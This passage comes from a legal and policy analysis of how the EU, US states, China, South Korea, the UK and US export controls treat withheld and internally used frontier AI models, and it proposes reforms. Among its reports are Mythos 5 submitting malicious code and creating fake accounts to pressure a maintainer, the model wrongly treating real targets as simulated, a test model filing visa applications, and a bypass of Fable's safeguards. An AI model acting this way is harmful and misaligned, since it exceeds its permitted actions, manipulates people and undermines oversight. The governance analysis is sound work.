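| What the public can read | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports, redacted audit report |

Illinois also requires a disclosure statement in every case if the developer works on, supplies or runs the model in the state. The exclusion for evaluation also applies in case 3, since these laws do not distinguish between partners inside and outside the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so SB 53 clearly covers their internal models, while the AI Act's coverage of them is uncertain. Crowell & Moring write that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to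 users in those states, but this leaves unclear whether they cover a foreign company that keeps its model entirely in-house.

### How much the summaries reveal

It is hard for outsiders to judge how the duty on internal use works in practice because the frameworks are public but the summaries are not. Pistillo notes that leading developers' safety policies include thresholds for models that can automate AI research. He also cites Meta's 2026 framework, which defines internal deployment as covering models available only to Meta's personnel. These documents describe what a company plans to do, but not whether it assessed a particular internal model or what it found.

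California's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, may not cover the internal-use summaries, because SB 53 only requires anonymised and combined information about critical safety incidents. New York's office can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models in its own reports, which begin in 2028.

Critics regarded SB 53 as weak from the start. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened it. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, which Wiener left out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener predicted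 that audits could return under the next governor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write.

The criticism is largely fair when applied to the summaries. The developer does the assessment, decides what the summary includes and, in California, can set the schedule. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the full assessment or test the model, while the Commission can do both once the AI Act applies. The office could still ask for more detail through the reporting system it must set up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

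Some parts of the law discourage empty or misleading summaries. A large developer can face a penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A covered employee who knows that a summary is wrong can report it. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. But the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have the duty.

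### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 discourages state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026, Cooley described the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation. *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still treated all three laws as enacted legislation, and in November Ziosi and colleagues were discussing how to implement California's. This suggests that neither Congress nor a court had displaced the laws by then.

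Federal rules could replace some state duties without overriding the state laws. California and New York may let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act only if that standard also required independent audits.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a US agency's contract for a withheld model barred the developer from disclosing certain risks, California could not require the developer to include those risks in a summary. The developer would still have to report on its staff's other uses of the model.

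## China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the US federal government

China and South Korea regulate AI mainly when a company supplies it to others, so their laws don't cover most internal use. The United Kingdom tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers and has no law that compels access. The US government went further than any of them in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. It relied on export control law in a way that many lawyers doubt.

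In this table, cases 3 to 5 refer to supply in the country concerned instead of the EU.

| Approach | Cases covered | What officials can compel |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The public version in case 5 | Inspections of the service, and explanations of its training data and algorithms |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Cases 4 and 5, if the system meets the compute and risk conditions; case 2 is doubtful | Documents, inspections and corrective orders |
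| UK testing | Any case, if the developer agrees | Nothing |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Any case, but only access by foreigners | A licence before any foreigner gets access |
| US testing agreements and the White House accord | Potentially any case, if the developer cooperates | Nothing |

### Services to the public in China

China's main rules on the subject are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in China, but expressly exclude companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it in-house without coming under the Measures. The AI Act has no equally clear exclusion for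 internal use.

The Measures do not define "the public". If a developer supplied a hacking model to ten vetted banks so they could check their own code, the banks' staff would hardly be the public in the ordinary sense. But the definition of a provider includes companies that supply services through a programming interface. If one of the banks built the model into an app for its customers, the public would be using it, and the Measures would probably apply to that service.

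Providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services to the public can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. These duties apply to the service, so selling a safeguarded version to the public does not bring a developer's restricted version under the Measures. The argument that the two versions are legally one model is important in the EU but has little relevance here.

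Later Chinese rules have not clearly closed this gap. The labelling rules of September 2025 require companies to mark AI-generated content, but they apply to online services that earlier rules already covered. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supervising safety. It does not itself require a developer to assess or report an unreleased model.

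An older set of rules, in force since December 2023, covers more of the research stage. Chinese companies doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee to review it. Outside experts must also review some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. An agent that attacks computer networks might fit that description. But the company's own committee does the first review, and the rules do not specifically address securing model weights or restricting access to a dangerous model.

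### Compute and supply in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties for AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by presidential decree and the same figure as in the US state laws. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses leading technology and its risks could seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. When the Act took effect, South Korean officials said no existing model met all the conditions. Mythos Preview appeared three months later and would be a strong candidate to meet them if its training reached the threshold.

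The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

Internal use alone does not appear to trigger these duties, because they apply only to "AI business operators", which the Act defines as companies that develop and provide AI or use it to offer products or services.

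It is less clear whether a developer that sells some models has duties for one it keeps in-house. The developer is already an AI business operator, and Article 32 refers to systems above the threshold without expressly limiting them to those the company offers. The article's reference to the system's whole life could also include the period before release. A South Korean developer with a powerful internal model would be unwise to assume that it has no duties. An American developer has a better defence, because the Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects the South Korean market or users there, which an internal model in San Francisco would not normally do.

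Supplying a model to a single South Korean company could be enough for the Act to apply, since the Act does not require a public release. This may already have happened with Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that US officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China. The officials were reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications provider.

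The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview with Anthropic's permission. AISI is a research organisation within a government ministry, not a regulator, and developers submit their models voluntarily. This testing can cover any of the five cases, including a model that no customer will ever use, but a developer can withdraw at any time.

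No statute specifies what AISI must publish about a model. Its arrangements with developers limit what it publishes, as does the danger of teaching readers how to carry out an attack. It has still published findings that were uncomfortable for Anthropic and for itself. In October, AISI (2026) reported that during its own cybersecurity tests three months earlier, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

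*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had acted this way. The researchers ran it in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. The public would probably not have learned this much about a restricted model through the AI Act, because most evaluation results under the Act go only to officials.

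AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched for approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials feared that US technology companies were becoming more protectionist.

Later in September, a White House request emerged as the explanation. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An administration official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump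 tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic's own explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

The US official described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, days after Mythos 5.1 launched. US officials may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. None of the reports identifies a law that would have required Anthropic to comply.

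On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The change allows developers to share unreleased models with AISI but does not require them to, so it does not by itself give the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

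A UK law could make these tests mandatory. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and the government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme that July. It had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has instead promoted a single set of global principles for frontier AI, which he plans to pursue through the UK's G20 presidency.

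### The US restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The White House first tried to influence who could use Mythos without issuing a formal order. Around the end of April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to the model, for a total of around 120. The White House opposed this on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the new users. Anthropic denied that it lacked computing power, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was discussing additional partners with the government.

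On 12 June the US government moved from persuasion to an order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' copy of a Bloomberg report.

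Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and also covered the company's foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

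The order responded to a suspected flaw in Fable's safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around them that gave users abilities close to those of Mythos. Gold (2026) identified the partner as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, AISI and private organisations.

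Anthropic objected to the process but did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It asked for a process based on statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

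### The legal basis for the restrictions

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it cited two legal provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
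- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision does not easily support an order this broad. It concerns military intelligence in named countries, whereas the letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world, including ordinary Fable subscribers. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

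Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user receives no such release, because the user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. Between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department published three opinions that treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power.

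The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access begins to look like transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States that version as an export.

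The department's legal case is considerably stronger for internal deployment. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that this is probably a release. The department could therefore have better grounds for denying a foreign researcher at Anthropic access to an unreleased model than for denying a foreign customer access to a public one. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software. That exemption might have helped Anthropic with Fable, but it would be much harder to claim for Mythos.

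Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, which may make the case moot.

### How the limits eased and what remains

The government restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable to the public.

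On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and neither has needed an export licence since. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models".

The promise about future models may matter more than the 18-day shutdown. A company that has agreed to cooperate, and has seen its products go offline within hours, has good reason to accept an informal request, even though the promise does not require government approval for each release. The September request about AISI fits this pattern, although no public document connects the two.

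In June the White House similarly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied without being ordered to, but said this should not become the normal procedure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

These controls reach further than the AI Act in one respect. A licence requirement can apply to a model in training if foreign engineers handle the weights, and to a restricted release however the partners use the model. But it only restricts who gets access, and does not require a developer to assess risks, write documentation or report what its American staff do with a model.

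Export controls could also conflict with the AI Act. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the June letter restricted access by foreign governments as well as companies. If the Commission demanded access to Mythos for an evaluation while such an order was in force, Anthropic might have to risk either a fine in the EU or prosecution in the US, unless the US government granted a licence.

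### Federal testing and the White House accord

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the US government. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that provide for access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements are voluntary, so the center's position is much like AISI's, but another part of the department has shown it can stop a model's sale overnight.

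An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a framework that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. Participation is again voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The period is tied to a public release, so it is unclear how the framework would apply to a model the developer never intends to release publicly.

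The White House accord of 29 September is less dependent on release. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page text at length. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways;
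- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls.

The words "during training" mean that the accord covers case 1, and the promise about hacking addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act mostly doesn't address these two areas. But the accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes, and the heads of other large technology companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. A company could therefore keep its promise while using a lenient auditor.

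President Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days from 4 October, or until about 1 February 2027, to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Within a week the task force appeared to go beyond voluntary promises. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. On 9 October the task force stated that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents as a matter of national security, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Eight days later the head of the task force,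 Jay Clayton, discussed the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). This suggests that there was probably no binding rule yet.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies keep their commitments, but missing one is still not illegal.

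## Proposed rules for withheld models

The EU could bring more internal use under the AI Act by rewriting the Guidelines, and it could immediately arrange outside testing with willing developers. It would need new legislation to cover models used only outside the EU, create special rules for restricted releases, or require permission before a release. The most useful change would be to require developers to notify and report once a model reaches a set level of compute or capability, because this duty would apply whatever they planned to do with the model.

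| Proposal | Cases it would reach | What the EU could do without new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment triggers the duties | 2 | Cover models that staff in the EU use |
| Notice and reports at set levels | All five | Ask signatories of the Code to report on internal models |
| Public or embedded evaluators | Potentially all five | Test models on the EU market, and others by agreement |
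| A legal category of restricted release | 4 and 5, and 3 if the law counts partners abroad | Put standards for vetting and logging in the Code |
| Prior authorisation | 3 to 5, or more if internal use also needs permission | Very little |

### Duties from the start of internal use

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue for treating internal and external use alike. Developers already take safety and security measures for the models they sell, and should not be able to skip these measures for a comparable model just because only their own staff use it. Pistillo argues that the Act already covers most internal use but still calls the matter an open question, which is a good reason for the Commission to settle it in writing.

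The Commission could make two additions to the Guidelines. The first would state that a systemic-risk model counts as placed on the market when staff in the EU first use an internal system containing it for ordinary work. The second would confirm that the exemption for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models, as the Commission has said in its published answers. A developer that has signed the Code would then have to submit its Model Report before its EU staff started using the model for ordinary work. These additions would cover case 2 when some of the staff are in the EU, although a court could still reject the Commission's interpretation.

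The Commission would also need a rule for when testing becomes use. Kwon and Casper describe two options. A functional rule would depend on whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A mechanical rule would limit how much total computation a company may use to run the model before the duties begin, whatever the company calls the work.

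The functional rule follows the risk more closely than a compute limit, but regulators would often have to rely on the company's account of the facts. A compute limit is easier to check, and it also restricts how much a company can use a model before securing it properly. But it would sometimes cover a large, harmless test and miss a single agent that damages the company's servers on its first day. The EU could use both rules and start the duties when either one first applies.

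Guidelines could not extend the duty to a model whose users are all in California, but legislators could by applying it to every company that sells a different general-purpose model in the EU. That would cover the internal models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not those of a laboratory with no products in Europe.

Critics can object that research and use overlap. When a model writes code for its successor, it does useful work and its developer also learns how to improve it, so a broad rule could burden harmless experiments. The functional rule avoids most of this problem, since a company does not rely on an interpretability experiment in the way it relies on a coding agent. The exclusion for scientific research would also remain. But neither version of the proposal would cover case 1, where a developer trains a dangerous model and shelves it.

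### Notice and reports whatever the release plan

A thief can do harm with an unreleased model, and the developer's employees can misuse it in secret. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) cites both risks as reasons to act before release, and adds that testing a model just before launch does little to prevent theft. This argument supports duties that begin when a company has a dangerous model, whether or not it plans to release the model.

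The most detailed proposal since Mythos is the reporting standard in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a risk report and argue in it that the deployment is safe. Under this standard, Anthropic would have written a report for Mythos Preview in February 2026, when its staff began using the model, instead of describing the risks in a system card six weeks later.

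The report would deal with two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer would give evidence of means, motive and opportunity:

| | Misbehaviour by the model | Misuse by an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of its ability to do AI research or to reason covertly | How much more it helps with an attack than public models do |
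| Motive | Results of tests that tempt it to misbehave, and records of past misconduct | Results of staff vetting, and records of security violations |
| Opportunity | Its permissions, and how the company monitors it | Who has access, and what would stop them from abusing it |

Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because publishing it could show a malicious employee where the defences are weak. The rest would be more suitable for a public summary. The standard also covers internal copies that have fewer safeguards than the public version of the same model, so a developer could not leave them out on the grounds that the model is already public.

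The guide is voluntary. It is designed to fit California's and New York's laws and the EU's Code, and its recommendations go beyond what any of them requires. The EU could turn it into law by requiring developers to report in three stages. A developer would notify the AI Office once it planned a training run above the compute threshold. It would send a first risk report before internal use began, or as soon as tests showed a listed dangerous ability. After that, it would report at fixed intervals and whenever the model's abilities or uses changed substantially.

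Kwon and Casper suggest triggers for the last two steps, including sophisticated deception, autonomous operation beyond set limits, advanced abilities in biology or chemistry, and a new high-stakes use. A hacking test could also serve as a trigger. Capability triggers would cover a small model with unusual skills that a compute threshold alone would miss.

This proposal would cover all five cases, including a model that nobody uses after testing. It would also help with a circular problem that Kwon and Casper identify. A regulator needs facts about a model to establish that the law applies, but often cannot demand those facts until it has done so. Officials learn from New York's registration duty which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have. With a notice for each model, they would know which models to ask about.

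The Act already requires early notice of a model that a developer intends to place on the EU market. The Commission could, through a revision of the Code, invite signatories to extend their Model Reports to internal models. A binding duty for models that will never reach the EU market would need legislation.

The best objection is that developers could avoid filing another report after the first by improving a model in small steps. They can train an internal model a little further every day, and under the existing laws they decide which changes are significant. For example, a rule might require a new report when a model's score on a hacking test rises by ten points. If the developer raises the score by four points in each of January, February and March, no single increase reaches the limit, although the total is twelve points.

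The EU could solve this by measuring every change against the last version reported. The March model would then be twelve points above that version, and the developer would have to report it. But the developer would still be in charge of the test, and only someone outside the company could check whether it had trained the model with the evaluations in mind, as Kwon and Casper warn companies could do.

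### Evaluators in secure facilities and inside companies

The Decoder reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the Code, told Politico after the Mythos announcement that governments or third parties need ways to examine such technology. A year before the announcement, Acharya and Delaney had recommended in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the US government expand its evaluations of internal systems and give developers intelligence support against attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to place outside evaluators inside their companies.

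A public evaluator could work in a secure facility. The developer would either deliver the model's weights there or provide a protected connection to the developer's machines. Officials with security clearance would test the model, including a version without safeguards, and the facility would delete any copy afterwards. The AI Office already has the power to demand this kind of access to a model on the EU market. For cases 4 and 5, it therefore needs a secure facility and trained staff more than a new law.

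An embedded evaluator would instead work at the company and see models as they changed. Kwon and Casper point to US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. For AI, this could range from keeping records an auditor can check to regular inspections and automated monitoring. Embedded evaluation suits internal models especially well, since they may change for months without a launch that would prompt a test.

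The two companies' pledges could cover all five cases, because an evaluator inside a company can examine a model before the company decides whether to release it. But a pledge leaves the company free to change the terms or end the arrangement. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic this year and still had to accept extensive redactions. A law could specify what evaluators may see, how long they stay and when they may alert the AI Office without the company's consent. The EU could negotiate such terms now, but it would need legislation to impose them for models that aren't on the EU market.

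Embedded evaluators might become too close to the company they study, particularly if it pays them or can decline to invite them back. Public appointment, fixed terms and regular rotation would reduce that risk. Moving the model to a secure facility gives evaluators more independence, but it may create a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. On balance, evaluators should do routine work on the company's premises, and the AI Office should ask for a model to be moved only when it has reason to doubt what it has seen there.

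The US government could obstruct either arrangement. In September, it asked developers to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. A European law could require Anthropic to give the AI Office access, but it could not bind the US Commerce Department, so any guarantee of access would also need an understanding with the US government.

### A legal category of restricted release

The Act has no separate rules for a developer that supplies a dangerous model to a few chosen organisations. The Decoder reports that Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament who advised the Commission on the Code, told Politico in April that it would be a good time to agree on disclosure rules and oversight mechanisms. A legal category of restricted release could include both, with rules on how a developer must vet its users, what it must log, who audits the arrangement and who has a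 fair claim to be included.

The chemicals regulation REACH already contains something similar. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Article 9 lifts that duty for five years if the company uses the substance for product and process orientated research, alone or with customers it has listed. According to the text in reachonline.eu's *Article 9*, the procedure works as follows:

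1. The company pays a fee and tells ECHA who it is, what the substance is, how it classifies any hazards, how much it expects to make or import, and the names and addresses of its customers.
2. ECHA checks that the notice is complete, gives it a number and informs the member states concerned.
3. The company may start two weeks after the notice unless ECHA tells it otherwise.
4. ECHA may set conditions to ensure that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance, in reasonably controlled conditions, that the public never receives it, and that the company collects what is left at the end.
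5. ECHA may extend the exemption by up to five years if the research programme justifies it, or by up to ten for medicines and for substances that are not on the market.

Officials must keep the information confidential, and the company can appeal against conditions or a refusal to extend the exemption. ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017) adds that the agency can impose conditions at any time during the exemption. The agency might require regular figures on the quantities used and lost, documents that trace those quantities, or confirmation from all customers that they follow the safety rules.

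The exemption covers only registration. The company must still classify and label the substance, obey any restrictions on it and obtain authorisation if the substance is on the EU's list of those that need it, unless a specific exemption applies. ECHA regards supply to listed customers as placing on the market, but REACH imposes fewer duties on a supplier that controls who receives the substance. The AI Act, on the better reading, also treats restricted supply as placing on the market, but it does not reduce the supplier's duties in return for that control.

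### The procedure applied to a Mythos-style preview

An equivalent for AI could take over most of these elements:

| REACH | A restricted preview of an AI model |
|---|---|
| Identity of the company and substance | Provider, pre-training run, version and safeguards |
| Hazard classification | Results of tests for hacking and other dangerous abilities |
| Estimated quantity | Expected number of users and volume of use |
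| List of customers | List of partners and the countries where their staff will use the model |
| Two-week wait | Two-week wait, during which the AI Office can stop the launch |
| Handling only by customers' staff, in controlled conditions | Named users, secure accounts and logs that an auditor can read |
| No supply to the public | No resale, and no use of the model in public products |
| Collection of what is left | Closed accounts and deletion of any local copies |
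| Five years, with a possible extension | Six months, with a possible extension |

Suppose Anthropic had planned to give its first European partner access to Mythos Preview on 16 March 2026. It would have sent the notice by 2 March, a week after its own staff began using the model. The notice would have listed the launch partners and the 40 or so other organisations due to receive access. If the AI Office had doubted one partner's security, it could have allowed the launch on condition that this partner waited. Anthropic would have had to update the list before adding the 150 organisations it invited later, and the AI Office could have asked how Anthropic had vetted them.

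In return, the law could suspend duties that are poorly suited to a restricted preview. Anthropic could give its training-data summary to the AI Office in confidence and publish it only when the preview ended. The law would keep the duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect its weights and report incidents, just as REACH keeps its rules on labelling and restrictions. The Commission could write the list and the conditions into the Code, but only legislation could suspend a duty in Article 53.

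The six months would have ended on 16 September. Anthropic would then have had to stop the preview, justify an extension or meet all the duties. By that date it had launched Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so the period would have to be tied to the pre-training run. Otherwise a developer could start a new period with every version number. Similarly, under REACH, a company can update its notice when a substance's composition varies but must submit a new one if the substance itself changes.

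### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A customer can rely on the Article 9 exemption only if it uses the substance for research. Research includes testing whether a substance works in a new application, so a bank's first experiments with Mythos might qualify by analogy. Using the model every week to check the bank's code would not qualify, because the bank would then be using a finished tool. An exact copy of Article 9 would therefore exclude most of what the Glasswing partners did. The AI version would need to cover defence as well as research.

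ECHA can also draw on existing law when it asks for controlled conditions, because the EU has long had rules to protect workers and the environment from chemicals. There is no comparable standard for how a developer should vet the users of a hacking model. The AI Office would first have to write one, with rules on things such as identity checks, separate accounts for each user and how quickly a partner must report a stolen password.

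A company can weigh a chemical and account for what it has used, lost and collected. This is harder with a model, because use doesn't deplete it and one stolen copy of the weights can become thousands. Ending API access is easier than collecting a chemical, since the developer only has to close the accounts. But the developer cannot take back what partners have learned, such as the details of an unknown browser flaw, so the conditions would have to cover how partners handle their findings as well as their access to the model.

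The two-week wait gives less protection than it seems to. ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022) explains that staff screen each complete file, send those of concern to an expert and close the others automatically. Member states then have 30 days to comment on a draft decision that imposes conditions, so a company could start work well before any conditions arrive. That gap may be tolerable for a chemical in a pilot plant, but a partner with access to a model like Mythos could do serious harm in the first few weeks. The AI Office would therefore need the power to delay access while it examined a doubtful case.

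Article 9 applies to substances that a company makes in the EU or imports. If an EU manufacturer wants the exemption to cover what it supplies to foreign customers, ECHA expects it to list them too. An American developer makes its model in the United States, so the same approach would not give the AI Office a list of partners in case 3. To get that list, legislators would have to require it from any company with other models on the EU market.

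### Who should receive access

Anthropic chose its own launch partners, all of them American. Bengio said he found it deeply concerning that technology companies, not regulators, decide how to handle such risks, The Decoder reported. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said the availability of such tools has major implications for national and European security and sovereignty. Daniel Privitera, the founder of the Berlin-based non-profit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for securing access.

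A developer has some good reasons to decide for itself who can use a withheld model. It knows the model best and can act quickly, and every additional user is another possible source of misuse or theft. But its choice also decides whose software becomes safer first, and a company will naturally think of its large customers and cloud suppliers before a regional hospital or the volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program.

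Governments don't necessarily make better choices than developers about who gets access to a withheld model. A European hospital had no more say in the White House's decisions about access to Mythos than in Anthropic's. If the EU made its own access list, companies would lobby to be on it.

Under a fairer system, whoever grants access to a withheld model would have to follow published criteria. These could include the harm a successful attack would cause and the applicant's ability to fix the flaws it finds and keep the model secure. Operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of important software could apply for access, and the developer would have to answer within a fixed time and give reasons. An independent body could review refusals. Legislators would have to create this right to apply, because nothing in the Act obliges a provider to supply a model to anyone.

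The law could force a developer to give a powerful hacking tool to an organisation that cannot protect it. A hospital with two IT staff, for example, might have an excellent claim under the first criterion but fail the other two. The hospital could still have its flaws found and repaired if a national agency or ENISA ran the model on its behalf and delivered the results, much as ENISA has used OpenAI's models to check an EU project's code. The law should therefore give organisations a right to a share of the protection, but grant direct access only to those that can handle the model.

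### Prior authorisation

A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create something close to prior authorisation. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and supply code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system.

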